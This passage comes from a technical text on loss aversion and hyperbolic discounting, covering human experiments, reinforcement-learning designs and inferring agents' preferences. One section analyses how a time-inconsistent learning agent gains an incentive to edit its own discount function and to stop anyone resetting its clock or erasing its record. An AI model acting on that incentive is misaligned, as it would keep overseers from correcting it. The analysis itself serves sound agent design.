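The news-driven agent and the quasi-hyperbolic agent differ most clearly in how they respond to a change in income. After bad news, the news-driven agent puts off part of the cut in spending, because an unexpected cut today hurts more than a cut tomorrow that it has had time to expect. After good news, it delays part of the increase. In Pagel's simulations, when income grew by an extra 1%, this agent's spending grew by 0.67% at once and another 0.27% in the next period. For a quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.8, the figures were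 0.94% and 0.01%, much the same as for an exponential agent. In American national data, the delayed response was about 0.23%.

Loss-averse and quasi-hyperbolic agents also differ in how they spend at retirement. Before retirement, income is uncertain, so a loss-averse agent with any ω below 1 overspends. Pagel assumes that income is certain after retirement, so an agent with ω of at least 1/λ stops overspending and its consumption drops. With ω = 0.6, the agent gives the future between 0.72 and 0.80 of the weight it gives the present until it retires, and equal weight from then on. A quasi-hyperbolic agent's β is the same before and after retirement, so its consumption doesn't drop for this reason.

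The news-driven agent's self-control also depends on whether the news is good or bad. The gap between what it does and what it would have committed to in advance is larger after good news. It puts the least weight on the future after bad news, but it would have committed to some of the extra spending that follows. Unlike a quasi-hyperbolic agent, it wouldn't choose to commit to the exponential agent's plan, because it also wants to protect itself from disappointment.

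Some of this evidence is weak. The assumption that retired people don't face much uncertainty is unrealistic, as Pagel says. Studies also disagree about whether consumption drops at retirement after accounting for extra cooking and lower work expenses. Both models can produce consumption that rises early in adult life and falls later, so that pattern doesn't help us choose between them. The delayed response to income is better evidence, though Pagel notes other possible explanations, such as the cost of adjusting spending.

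Pagel also fitted the news model to American household spending between 1980 and 2002. The working paper reports estimates of λ between 2.3 and 2.4 and of ω between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent with these values would keep to its plan under certainty but overspend under uncertainty. The model passed a statistical test of fit that the standard exponential model failed, but it had three more parameters to adjust, and the comparison didn't include a hyperbolic agent. In the published version, Pagel (2017) says the estimates match those from experiments. The λ estimates are higher than the average of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues later found. The difference matters because, with λ = 1.7, an agent would keep to its plan under certainty only if ω were at least 0.59, which is about the top of Pagel's range.

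### Do people's goals work this way?

In many psychology experiments, people with harder goals perform better, but in most of these the experimenter assigned the goal. Comparing people who set their own goals with people who set none is difficult, because the second group may set goals privately. In one study, 6 of the 17 people in the group without goals said afterwards that they had set one.

Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger (2024), in *Does goal revision undermine self-regulation through goals?*, avoided this problem by having everyone set a goal and varying when they set it. Their participants were 326 men in Denmark, who could earn money online by counting the zeros in tables of zeros and ones. They recruited only men because earlier studies had found smaller effects, or none, for women. The pay per table fell as a participant completed more of them, and he could stop whenever he liked. There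 was no penalty for missing the goal.

Three of the four groups set a goal five days before the work, and the fourth set one just before starting. Two of the early groups also had an unannounced chance to revise their goal just before starting. During the work, the screen showed one of these two groups its original goal and the other its revised goal.

If people use goals to control a present bias, they should set higher goals five days ahead than on the day. The early goals were indeed higher, by 34 tables on average, or 0.23 standard deviations. Men who set an early goal and could not revise it did 0.17 standard deviations more work than men who set a late one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Men who set an early goal, revised it on the day and saw the revised goal on screen did 0.40 standard deviations more work than the late group, a statistically significant difference.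 Since both the men who revised their goals and the late group were looking at a goal they had set that day, the earlier goal must have made the difference.

The revisions fit the theory less well. Of the men who could revise their goal, 64% did, lowering it by 56 tables on average. If lowering a goal felt like a loss, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the revised goals should have stayed higher than the goals of men who had never set an early one, but Kaiser and colleagues found no significant difference. The men seem to have set a new goal from scratch and then worked partly towards the old one anyway. That fits a reference point that mixes old and new goals, but the model didn't predict that people could lower a goal so freely. Reminding the men of their original goal instead of the revised one didn't make them work more.

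A goal can't restrain an agent that has stopped expecting to meet it, so it matters how quickly the reference point moves. Kaiser and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people adjusted their reference points almost at once and field studies in which they adjusted them slowly. They also mention an experiment by Koch and Nafziger in which daily goals led to more work than equivalent weekly ones. Suvorov and van de Ven's model allows for this result. A weekly goal lets people wait for an easier day, but if hard days tend to come together, waiting only squeezes the work into fewer days.

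A field trial of household energy use, which ran from June to October 2018, is less encouraging. It let a random group of smartphone app users set themselves energy targets. Löschel, Rodemeier and Werthschulte (2019) registered the trial in *Goals as Commitment Device* and planned to report results separately for people with different degrees of present bias. Their results paper, *Can self-set goals encourage resource conservation?* (2023), estimates that the feature had no effect on energy use, that people who had it used the app less, and that the average user would have paid €7.41 to avoid it. The goal-setting model has trouble explaining why users would pay to avoid the feature, because an agent that chooses its own goals wisely can always ignore an offer to set another one.

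## Building the combined system as a reinforcement learner

The agents in earlier examples faced problems small enough to solve by hand. An agent that meets thousands of situations usually has to learn by trial and error, and reinforcement learning is the standard way to build one. The builder describes the task as a Markov decision process, and the agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a whole run.

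### The Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation. If V(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from state s onwards, then

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γ · V(s′)]

where r is the reward for taking action a, and s′ is the state that follows. An agent that knows V only has to look one step ahead. It can learn V from experience by repeatedly moving its estimate for the state it was in towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the state it reached.

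The equation works because rewards add up and discounting is exponential. Since rewards add up, whatever the agent has already collected raises the value of all its options equally, so it can ignore the past. Exponential discounting makes the rest of the return look the same from every step:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ · (r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The part in brackets is a return with the same discount function, starting one step later. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't have this property. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Factoring 1/2 out of the last three leaves weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which is a hyperbola with k = 0.5, so a single V can't be right for both steps.

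### Three places for the kink

The easiest way to make a learner loss-averse is to apply the value function v to each reward as it arrives, which is the value-first order described earlier. This only redefines the reward, so the Bellman equation still holds and every standard method still works. With λ = 2 and no discounting, a run with rewards of +10 and −8 scores 10 − 16 = −6, although the agent finishes 2 ahead. The score also depends on how the builder divides time into steps, because the same run would score +2 if both rewards arrived in one step.

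If the builder applies v to the total return instead, the run scores +2 however it is divided, but the agent must then track what it has gained so far as well as the state of the environment. Suppose its last decision is whether to accept an even chance of winning 10 or losing 8. If it has gained nothing so far, the bet is worth 5 − 8 = −3, so it refuses. If it is already 10 ahead, accepting leaves it with 20 or 2, an average of 11, which is more than the 10 it keeps by refusing, so it accepts. The best action is different in the two cases even though the state of the environment is the same.

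*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Marthe and colleagues that without this tracking, an agent that plans step by step from the state alone can maximise the expected value of only linear and exponential functions of the return, neither of which has a kink. The proof applies to runs of limited length with no discounting.

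The builder could also measure gains and losses from what the agent expects, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. The reference point then depends on the policy and the best policy depends on the reference point, so the builder has to solve for both together. There can be more than one solution. Suppose only gains and losses count, losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2), and the agent can choose a sure 10 or an even chance of 23 or 3. If it expects to take the sure 10, the sure 10 is the better choice, and if it expects to gamble, the gamble is.

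- If it expects the sure 10, the gamble is worth 6.5 − 7 = −0.5, so it takes the 10.
- If it expects the gamble, its reference point is 13. The gamble is worth 5 − 10 = −5 and the sure 10 is worth −6, so it gambles.

A learner that uses its average past reward as the reference point gambles whenever that average is above 11. Both policies sustain themselves, so early luck can determine which one the learner settles on.

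*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses a theorem by Leclerc to address this circular problem in games with a finite number of strategies. If each player's reference point stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the strategies, the theorem guarantees a set of strategies and reference points that are consistent with each other. It doesn't guarantee that there is only one.

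### Planning backwards with a record of the past

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) combines a function of the total return with any discount function that never rises with delay. The method can therefore produce an agent that is both loss-averse and hyperbolic.

The agent first needs a record of its past reward, which Pires and colleagues call the stock. After each step, it adds the new reward to the stock and divides the sum by D(t+1)/D(t), the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when delayed one more step. This keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. With k = 1, a reward of 10 now and −8 on the next step has a discounted total of 10 − 4 = 6. After the first reward, the stock is 10 ÷ ½ = 20. Adding the −8 gives 12, and multiplying by the current weight of ½ gives the same total of 6. The agent can therefore use its stock at every step to work out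 how an action would change the total as valued from the start.

The policy also has to depend on the step number, because hyperbolic discounting gives each step a different ratio between present and future weights. The agent therefore chooses its action based on the state, the stock and the step number.

The learner finds this policy by backward induction. At the last step, for every combination of state and stock, it picks the action that gives the total return the highest expected value under v. It then moves back one step and does the same, holding its later choices fixed. For each combination it stores the whole distribution of future returns, because how often the total will fall below the kink can't be calculated from an average.

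In a two-step run with k = 1 and λ = 2, the agent first chooses between a sure gain of 4 and an even chance of winning 12 or losing 2. On the next step, it can accept an even chance of winning 20 or losing 16, amounts that discounting reduces to 10 and 8.

Working backwards, the agent finds that it should refuse the second bet if its total so far is between −6 and 6. It would therefore refuse after taking the sure 4 or losing 2. After winning 12 it would accept, raising its expected score from 12 to 13. The first gamble is then worth half of 13 minus half of 4, or 4.5, so the agent prefers it to the sure 4. Without the second bet, the two options would both be worth 4.

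The builder sets the reference point by choosing the stock at the start of the run. With an initial stock of −50, the total counts as a gain only above 50. Pires and colleagues use the same method to give one trained agent different tasks. Their function is −|x|, which is highest at zero, so an agent that gets 1 for each apple and starts with a stock of −3 collects exactly three apples.

Moghimi and colleagues' algorithm can also choose the reference point r, by maximising r + E[f(G − r)], where G is the return and f is the kinked function. Without the added r, the agent would set its reference point as low as possible and count every outcome as a gain. If f has a slope of 2/3 for gains and 3/2 for losses, then λ = 2.25 and the best r is the level that the return falls below 40% of the time. The score then equals two thirds of the average return plus one third of the average over the worst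 40% of runs. This reference point depends on the policy, but the algorithm chooses it to maximise the score, so it needn't match what the agent expects.

### Which kinked functions work

Backward induction finds the best policy only if the objective meets a condition that Pires and colleagues call indifference to mixtures. If the agent rates one set of prospects at least as highly as another in every situation it could reach, it must also do so before it knows which situation it will reach. Otherwise, the best choices at each later step might not form the best plan.

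Every agent that maximises the expected value of some function of the return meets the condition, because the value of a random mixture is the average of the values of its parts. The function can have any shape, including any λ and diminishing sensitivity.

Probability weighting violates the condition. Suppose a run has a 28% chance of reaching the earlier choice between a certain 100 and a 90% chance of 120, and otherwise pays nothing. With the 1992 weights and linear value, an agent that has reached the choice prefers the 100, so backward induction selects it. At the start of the run, however, a plan to take the 100 is worth 30.8 and a plan to try for the 120 is worth 35.0. Pires and colleagues prove that whenever an objective fails the condition, choosing step by step goes wrong in this way in some Markov decision process.

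The earlier method of Pires and colleagues, which uses exponential discounting and doesn't use the current time, has two further conditions. Multiplying all outcomes by the discount factor must never reverse a preference, and for endless runs their guarantee also requires a limit on how steep the function can be. The table applies all three conditions to four ways of scoring the total return.

| Scoring of the total return | Mixtures | Shrinking | Limited slope |
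|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines with loss weight λ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1992 value function | Yes | Yes | No |
| The total itself plus η times the 1992 value function | Yes | No | No |
| 1992 value function with probability weights | No | Yes | No |

Moghimi and colleagues' method requires only the mixtures condition when the run has a known last step, so it covers the first three rows. The 1992 function fails the slope condition because it is infinitely steep at zero.

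Hyperbolic discounting also causes a problem in endless runs, because the share of value that survives one more step approaches 1, and the repeated updates that normally settle on the right values may then fail to. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping that share at a number below 1, which makes discounting exponential from some point on. They prove that an agent with a smooth exponential utility function loses little if it also ignores risk after a long enough time, but they say the proof doesn't extend to utility functions with a kink.

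A kink on the total return can stop mattering. If rewards are positive, the stock eventually becomes so large that no future loss could bring the total back below the reference point. From then on the agent maximises its expected return or, if the function is flat above the kink, is indifferent to further gains. To keep the agent loss-averse throughout a long run, the builder therefore has to move the reference point or put the kink on each reward.

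### Six plans on one grid

To show that risk and delay interact, Moghimi and colleagues place an agent in the corner of an eight-by-eight grid where it can move only up or right. Six cells on the diagonal end the run. The agent reaches the first after two moves, the second after four, and so on. Its only real decision is which one to aim for. Each of the six except the fourth has two equally likely payoffs.

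Each agent combines one of two discount functions with one of three attitudes to risk. Risk-neutral agents maximise the expected value of the return G, while the others maximise −(1/θ) · log E[e^(−θG)], where a higher θ means more risk aversion. Each of the six combinations leads to a different cell.

| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2nd cell (70 or 0) | 1st cell (40 or 0) |
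| θ = 0.5 | 3rd cell (40 or 10) | 5th cell (70 or 20) |
| θ = 1.5 | 4th cell (20 for certain) | 6th cell (40 or 30) |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent stop earlier and the risk-averse agents stop later. The hyperbola falls faster at first and more slowly afterwards, which shifts the risk-neutral agent towards the nearest gamble and the risk-averse agents towards the distant, safer payoffs.

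These risk-averse agents are extreme: with θ = 0.5, an even chance of 32 or nothing is worth no more than a sure 1.39. They also have no kink at a reference point. On the same grid, a loss-averse agent with λ = 2.25 and utility that is linear in gains and in losses picks the same cells as the risk-neutral agent, wherever its reference point lies. Its choice changes only once λ is above 6.5. The example shows that the two settings can interact, but loss aversion of ordinary strength would have no effect here.

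In a second test, an agent invests 100 and can buy a goal costing 100 halfway through or one costing 150 at the end, with the later goal worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, a risk-neutral hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 44% of runs, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. Moghimi and colleagues attribute this to impatience and preference reversals, but impatience alone is enough to explain it. The hyperbolic agent weights the later date 70% as heavily as the earlier one, and the exponential agent weights it 86% as heavily. An exponential agent with γ = 0.976 would also weight it 70% as heavily, and since rewards arrive on only these two dates, it would have the same best policy as the hyperbolic agent.

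### One clock or a new clock at every step

Moghimi and colleagues call their agent time-consistent because the policy that is best at the start stays best at every later decision. The policy stays best because the agent's clock starts only once. This is the single-clock agent described earlier, whose weights stay proportional to the first day's, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. The agent becomes more patient as the run goes on. If k starts at 0.05, the value Moghimi and colleagues use for video games, it falls to about 0.001 after 1,000 steps.

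An agent that restarts its clock at every step keeps k at 0.05 throughout. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built an early agent of this kind with deep learning. They used the fact that a hyperbola is an average of exponentials:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) · γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) · γ^(1/k − 1)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. When k = 1, this is a plain average. A network can therefore learn values for several exponential discount factors, each with its own valid Bellman equation, and combine them into an approximately hyperbolic value. Fedus and colleagues also found that learning over several horizons at once often improved a strong game-playing agent, even apart from hyperbolic discounting.

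Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that this agent's values and policy don't depend on time, so it can't model preference reversals. That wording is confusing, because an agent that restarts its clock does abandon its plans. It can't, however, make different choices in the same state at different times. On day 0, a single-clock agent with k = 0.1 takes 100 now over 150 in ten days, but when offered the same choice on day 30, it waits for the 150. No policy that ignores the time can reproduce this. Schultheis and colleagues derive a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation in which both the values and the policy depend on how long the run has lasted.

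The method also fits badly with the reason Fedus and colleagues give for it. They follow Sozou in treating hyperbolic discounting as a response to an unknown hazard, which in their model takes a new value at the start of each run. An agent that has survived for a while has evidence that the hazard is low, so it should give more weight to the patient learners. The method ignores this evidence because it keeps the original weights. Moghimi and colleagues instead multiply each learner's weight by γ^t and rescale, which is the same calculation as Bayes' rule. If two learners with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 start with equal weights, the patient one has 97% of the weight after five steps.

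Averaging causes another error if each learner assumes that it will follow its own best policy, as in Schultheis and colleagues' description of the method. Suppose again that k is 0.1, and that on day 30 the agent will choose between 100 that day and 150 on day 40. The impatient learners' estimates assume the agent will take the 100, and the patient learners' estimates assume it will wait for the 150. On day 0 the combined estimate is about 31, although the better plan, waiting for the 150, is worth only 30. In Moghimi and colleagues' version, every learner instead evaluates the same next action.

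Moghimi and colleagues compared their agent with the version that restarts its clock, using 50 Atari games and training each agent three times per game. Their agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Part of this advantage came from knowing the time, because when the other agent also received the time as an input, theirs scored higher in 33 games and the median improvement fell to 8%. Their agent also scored higher in 36 games than an agent that learned over the same horizons but acted only on the longest one, although that agent didn't receive the time.

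All the agents in the game comparisons were risk-neutral, so the results don't test a kink. Game scores also measure success only indirectly for an agent that maximises a hyperbolically discounted total, because making the agent more patient can raise its score without making it better at its own objective.

### Learning with full prospect theory

A builder who also wants probability weighting can evaluate whole policies instead of using backward induction. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Prashanth and colleagues estimate a policy's prospect-theory value from sampled returns, then adjust the policy to raise it.

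Suppose ten trial runs of a policy end with one gain of 100 and nine losses of 5. The method sorts the returns and applies the decision weights to their observed frequencies. With the 1992 formulas, the 10% chance of the gain gets a weight of 0.186 and the 90% chance of the loss gets 0.775. The policy then scores about +3.5, compared with −2.6 using the true probabilities. Because the search compares complete policies from the start of the run, it produces a committed agent. If the agent recalculated halfway through, it might prefer a different policy, like the gambler in the casino.

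Waldner and colleagues model people with prospect theory and AI agents with expected utility, then simulate games between the two in which each player has two actions. The prospect-theory learner estimates payoffs with Q-learning, a common way to learn the value of each action from experience. It then chooses the action with the highest prospect-theory value instead of the highest average payoff. In some simulations the behaviour is barely distinguishable from that of ordinary players, while in others it shows anomalies that prospect theory predicts.

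Probability weighting causes a problem in games because it violates betweenness, which requires a random mixture of two gambles to be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. With the 1992 weights and linear value, a sure 100 and a 90% chance of 140.5 are each worth 100, but a coin toss between them is worth only about 95. Some games have an equilibrium only if players randomise between actions they like equally, and a player who values the mixture less than either action may refuse to. Leclerc's theorem avoids this problem by treating the randomness as the other players' uncertainty about what someone will do. When the reference point is the expected outcome, only the theorem's equilibria with randomness can differ from those of standard game theory.

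### What rewards can't express

It might seem that a clever enough reward function could produce any of these agents. For probability weighting, this is impossible. Let R(h) be the discounted sum of rewards along a complete history h of a run. A policy gives each history a probability P(h), so its value is

Σ P(h) · R(h)

If two policies give the same results in some event, the histories in that event add the same amount to both policies' sums. Changing the shared results can't affect which sum is larger, so the agent satisfies independence. The proof holds whatever the rewards depend on, so even rewards based on the whole history can't reproduce the choices of an agent that violates independence.

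A kink on the total return satisfies independence, but a Markov reward can't express it. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, so the best action in a state never depends on what the agent collected earlier. But the agent in the example accepted a bet when it was 10 ahead and refused the same bet when it was level.

Adding the running total to the state solves this. On each step the builder pays the agent

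v(new total) − v(old total)

and the payments add up to v of the final total, apart from the constant v of the starting total. With λ = 2, rewards of +10 and −8 become 10 and −8. In the opposite order they become −16 and +18, and the sum is still 2. For a hyperbolic agent with a single clock, the running total uses the first day's weights, the state includes the time, and the learner applies no further discounting. A standard method can then learn the policy without storing whole distributions. Pires and colleagues describe a general conversion of this kind, though they also find objectives that only the method with distributions can optimise.

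### Why an inconsistent agent would change its later self

An agent that restarts its discounting at every step can benefit from controlling its own future behaviour. In the example with the dealer, a sophisticated agent that foresaw taking the 100 on day 30 was willing to pay up to 5 on day 0 to guarantee the 150 on day 40. A person might commit to the later option by signing a contract, while a program could remove the earlier option, pass the decision to another program or edit its own discount function, if it has actions that allow this.

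Of these, editing the discount function solves the problem for every later choice at once. To keep its plans in every environment, the agent needs a successor whose weights are proportional to its own on day 0. It would therefore keep measuring delays from day 0, so that its k on day 30 is effectively 0.025 instead of 0.1. It wouldn't switch to exponential discounting, because that would change the trade-offs it cares about now. If it first got the chance to edit itself on day 30, it would lock in that day's weights instead.

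A learning agent may acquire this incentive without anyone programming foresight into it. If it estimates values from its actual later choices, it will learn that reaching day 30 unbound leads to the 100, and that removing this option is worthwhile. If its estimates assume that it will later act on today's preferences, it behaves like a naive agent and has no reason to pay for a commitment.

Computing an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves makes its behaviour predictable but doesn't remove its incentive to stop later selves from changing its plan. Unless the purpose is to imitate people who break their plans, the builder should measure all delays from one fixed starting time instead of restarting the clock at each decision. Even then, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from resetting the clock or erasing its record of past gains, since either would make it abandon its plan.

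An agent with exponential discounting and a fixed kink on each reward has no clock or record to protect, and an ordinary learner can handle it. But the agent isn't hyperbolic, and it penalises every setback, including those it later makes up for. To combine hyperbolic discounting with a kink on the total return, a builder must store both the time and the running total, and should keep them where neither a restart nor the agent's own actions can change them.

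## Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour

An agent that refuses good bets and abandons its plans may have loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting built into its objective, or it may have neither. This ambiguity matters to people who test trained agents or build assistants that must infer what their users want, because they can observe only choices.

### Caution without loss aversion

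*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) describes an agent that behaves as if it were loss-averse, although its objective does not weight losses more heavily than gains. The agent's reward at each step is the change in its balance. It uses true probabilities and discounts exponentially. If the balance falls to zero or below, the run ends with a penalty.

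At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes the balance by a fixed amount, and a risky one, which raises it with probability p and lowers it otherwise. In the case Chen calls growth, both actions raise the balance on average, and the risky one raises it more. In the main example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky one has a 65% chance of adding 24 and a 35% chance of subtracting 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor γ is 0.95 and the penalty is 100.

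An agent that considered only its next reward would always gamble. Chen's agent plays safe whenever its balance is 30 or less, because a loss would then end the run. The agent would incur the penalty and lose future rewards worth up to 5.1/0.05 = 102. Starting from a balance of 1, it takes 30 safe steps before it begins to gamble.

Suppose an observer doesn't know about the catastrophe and assumes that the agent weights each step's losses by λ. The safe action is then worth 1 and the risky one is worth 15.6 − 10.5λ. The observer would conclude that λ is above 1.39 from the agent's safe choices at low balances, but below 1.39 from its risky choices at high balances. This contradiction rules out a kink that moves with the agent's balance as the explanation, though a kink at a fixed level could produce it.

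In decline, both actions lower the balance on average, and the safe one lowers it less. In Chen's example, the safe action subtracts 16. The risky one has a 40% chance of adding 30 and a 60% chance of subtracting 50, for an average of −18. The agent usually takes the safe action, but it gambles when its balance is 16 or less, because the safe action would then certainly end the run. A win would postpone the end, and discounting makes a later penalty less bad. In all 69 versions of decline that Chen tried, the agent gambled when it was closest to the catastrophe.

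The same agent therefore avoids risk when its prospects are good and seeks it when they are poor. Prospect theory attributes a similar pattern in people to diminishing sensitivity.

### The long-run loss ratio

Chen also compares how much a loss lowers the agent's expected future return with how much a win raises it. This ratio settles at a constant when the agent is far from the catastrophe in growth.

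To find the constant, let u(S) be the amount by which the catastrophe reduces the agent's expected return when its balance is S. In the main example, u(S) is 102 minus the actual expected return. At high balances the agent always gambles, so

u(S) = γ · [p · u(S + win) + (1 − p) · u(S − loss)]

The immediate rewards don't appear because they are the same with or without the catastrophe. The solution shrinks by a constant proportion for each extra unit of balance. Let z be the fraction of u that remains after a win. If a loss is r times as large as a win, it multiplies u by z^(−r). Dividing the equation by u(S) gives

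γ · [p · z + (1 − p) · z^(−r)] = 1

where z is between 0 and 1. A win removes a share 1 − z of the reduction, and a loss adds z^(−r) − 1, so the long-run ratio is

(z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

With p = 0.65, r = 1.25 and γ = 0.95, z is 0.600 and z^(−1.25) is 1.893. The ratio is 0.893/0.400, or 2.23, which is close to the 1992 estimate of λ, 2.25. The formula also fits Chen's simulations, with a median error of 0.14% across 343 versions of growth.

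The match between 2.23 and 2.25 has limited significance. The 2.23 compares a loss of 30 with a win of 24, whereas λ compares equal amounts. For a loss and a gain of 24 each, the same agent's ratio is 1/z, or 1.67. If the gamble has equal stakes, the ratio is 2.14 at p = 0.65, but it ranges from 1.55 at p = 0.55 to 4.34 at p = 0.80, so the model gives no particular reason to expect a value near 2.

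The ratio also has almost no effect on the agent's choices at high balances. Because u(S) is close to zero there, a win or a loss hardly changes it, and the immediate rewards decide the choice. The agent always gambles at these balances, so an observer who saw only those choices would find no loss aversion. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of the psychological λ.

The model leaves out reference points, framing and probability weighting. It has one balance, two actions and one catastrophe, and Chen doesn't claim that it explains human loss aversion. Chen suggests that the formula is relevant to experiments in which λ changes with the range of gains and losses. But participants in those experiments judged single gambles with no risk of ruin, so it isn't clear why the formula would apply to them.

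Chen trained a Q-learning agent that didn't know the odds, and it learned to avoid risk near the catastrophe during growth and to gamble near it during decline. A tester who sees a trained agent avoid risk near failure therefore can't conclude that its builder gave it a kinked utility function.

### Changed plans without inconsistency

Apparent present bias can come from an ordinary objective too, because an observer often can't see what an agent has learned between its choices.

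In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week in advance. When the snack arrived and they could choose again, only about 20% chose the healthy one. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that time-consistent people could produce these numbers. Suppose that in 80% of cases a person ends up preferring the unhealthy snack by a margin of 1. In the other 20%, they have eaten too much and prefer the healthy snack by a margin of 5. Someone who doesn't yet know which it will be should order the healthy snack, because its expected advantage is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.

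If 38% of people don't know which snack they will want on the day, and all of them order the healthy one, while the other 62% know and order what they will want, then about 50% order the healthy snack (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). On the day, only 20% of each group want it. About 30% of people therefore switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though nobody is present-biased.

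Strack and Taubinsky prove that data like these can rule out very little. Their main theorem covers options along a line, such as how much of a job to do this week rather than next week, and assumes that the agent likes options less the further they are from its favourite. The observer may know how the agent ranks all the options in advance and how often it has each possible ranking later. Even then, some time-consistent expected utility maximiser would fit the data, unless the agent ranks two options one way in advance and the opposite way every time it chooses later.

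When an agent plans to split its work evenly, for instance, its later choices rule out time consistency only if it revises the plan in the same direction every time. One exception in a hundred lets the data fit a time-consistent agent, because the choices show which option the agent prefers each time but not how strongly, and the exception could be the occasion when the choice matters most. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no study of revised choices that had found such a complete reversal.

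Knowing the agent's utility function doesn't settle the matter either. In Strack and Taubinsky's example, an agent plans to spend half its money in period 1 and half in period 2. When period 1 comes, it spends either 5/7 or 1/3 of the money, equally often. Its utility is logarithmic, but its need for money varies. Call the needs in the two periods θ₁ and θ₂, and suppose each averages 1. If the agent has present bias β, the ratio of its period 1 spending to its period 2 spending is θ₁/(βθ₂). The observer has seen ratios of 5/2 and 1/2.

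- If the agent learned only about its needs in period 1, θ₁ must have been 2.5β or 0.5β. These average 1.5β, which has to equal 1, so β is 0.67.
- If it learned only about its needs in period 2, θ₂ must have been 0.4/β or 2/β. These average 1.2/β, so β is 1.2, a bias towards the future.
- If it learned about both, β could be 1. Needs of 1.25 and 0.5 on one occasion and 0.75 and 1.5 on the other produce exactly the ratios that the observer saw.

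In a similar example about dividing work between two dates, the same data fit values of β from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the agent learns and how quickly effort becomes more burdensome. Strack and Taubinsky also reexamine an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which people seemed present-biased about effort. They calculate that if the burden of working can vary on both dates, the results fit any β between 0.66 and 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates.

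If an agent departs from its plan even occasionally, some time-inconsistent agent could have made the same choices, so these results don't show that people are time-consistent.

### Evidence that would settle it

An observer can do better by measuring how strongly the agent prefers each option. Suppose an experimenter also asks people how much money, payable much later, they would give up to get the snack they prefer. A week ahead, someone would give up $1 for the healthy snack. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack in 80% of cases and $5 for the healthy one in 20%. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one, rather than the $1 they would have given up a week ahead. A time-consistent person wouldn't give these answers if hunger doesn't change the value of later money and each dollar is worth the same over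 such small amounts.

This method can also measure β. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.8 that asks for $8 of later pay to do an extra task next week will ask for $10 on average to do it immediately. The delay before payment reduces the value of the pay in both cases, but β discounts the effort only when the task is next week. Augenblick and Rabin have used this design with real work. In the published version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) conclude that studies of revised choices need stronger assumptions than researchers may have realised, but that pricing the options can identify time inconsistency.

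Paying to remove one's own later options is also evidence of inconsistency, since a time-consistent agent gains nothing from having fewer options. The evidence is imperfect because a naive agent sees no reason to pay, a sophisticated one may value flexibility more than commitment, and some people accept such offers by mistake. An observer also cannot infer the size of β from the decision to pay.

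Repeating an experiment on the same people can show how much of their behaviour comes from passing circumstances. In a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, switching to unhealthier food on one occasion had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.33 with switching on another. Strack and Taubinsky square these figures and say that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation, which is probably too low. If behaviour on each occasion reflects the same stable tendency plus unrelated noise, the correlation itself is the share of the variation that the tendency explains. That share is 20% to 33%, so most of the variation still comes from something else.

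Sophisticated agents are also hard to identify because their choices depend on what they would do in situations they avoid, which an observer never sees. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) reviews an attempt by Blow and colleagues to test for quasi-hyperbolic discounting using only the choices that people actually make, and describes the problem as very challenging. The paper does work out which behaviour fits an equilibrium among successive selves, using several observed sequences of choices and fewer assumptions about the form of the preferences.

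### Recovering preferences from biased choices

Sometimes an observer has good reason to think that an agent is biased and wants to know what the agent values. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In its simplest form, it assumes that the behaviour is the best way to get those rewards, so it infers the wrong rewards when the agent plans badly.

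Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer an agent's preferences using a model that includes its biases. In their example, Alice is a naive hyperbolic discounter who heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and stops there. Her route is a poor one whichever place she prefers, because she never reaches the café and another doughnut shop is closer to where she starts. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

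A version with invented numbers shows how much an observer can learn from Alice's walk. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her and a café meal is worth C. The nearest doughnut shop is three minutes from her starting point. The café is nine minutes away in another direction, and the second doughnut shop is six minutes along that route. Alice discounts by 1/(1 + kt), with t in minutes. She sets out for the café instead of the nearest doughnut, so

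C/(1 + 9k) > 10/(1 + 3k)

When she reaches the second shop, the café is three minutes away and she stops for a doughnut, so

10 > C/(1 + 3k)

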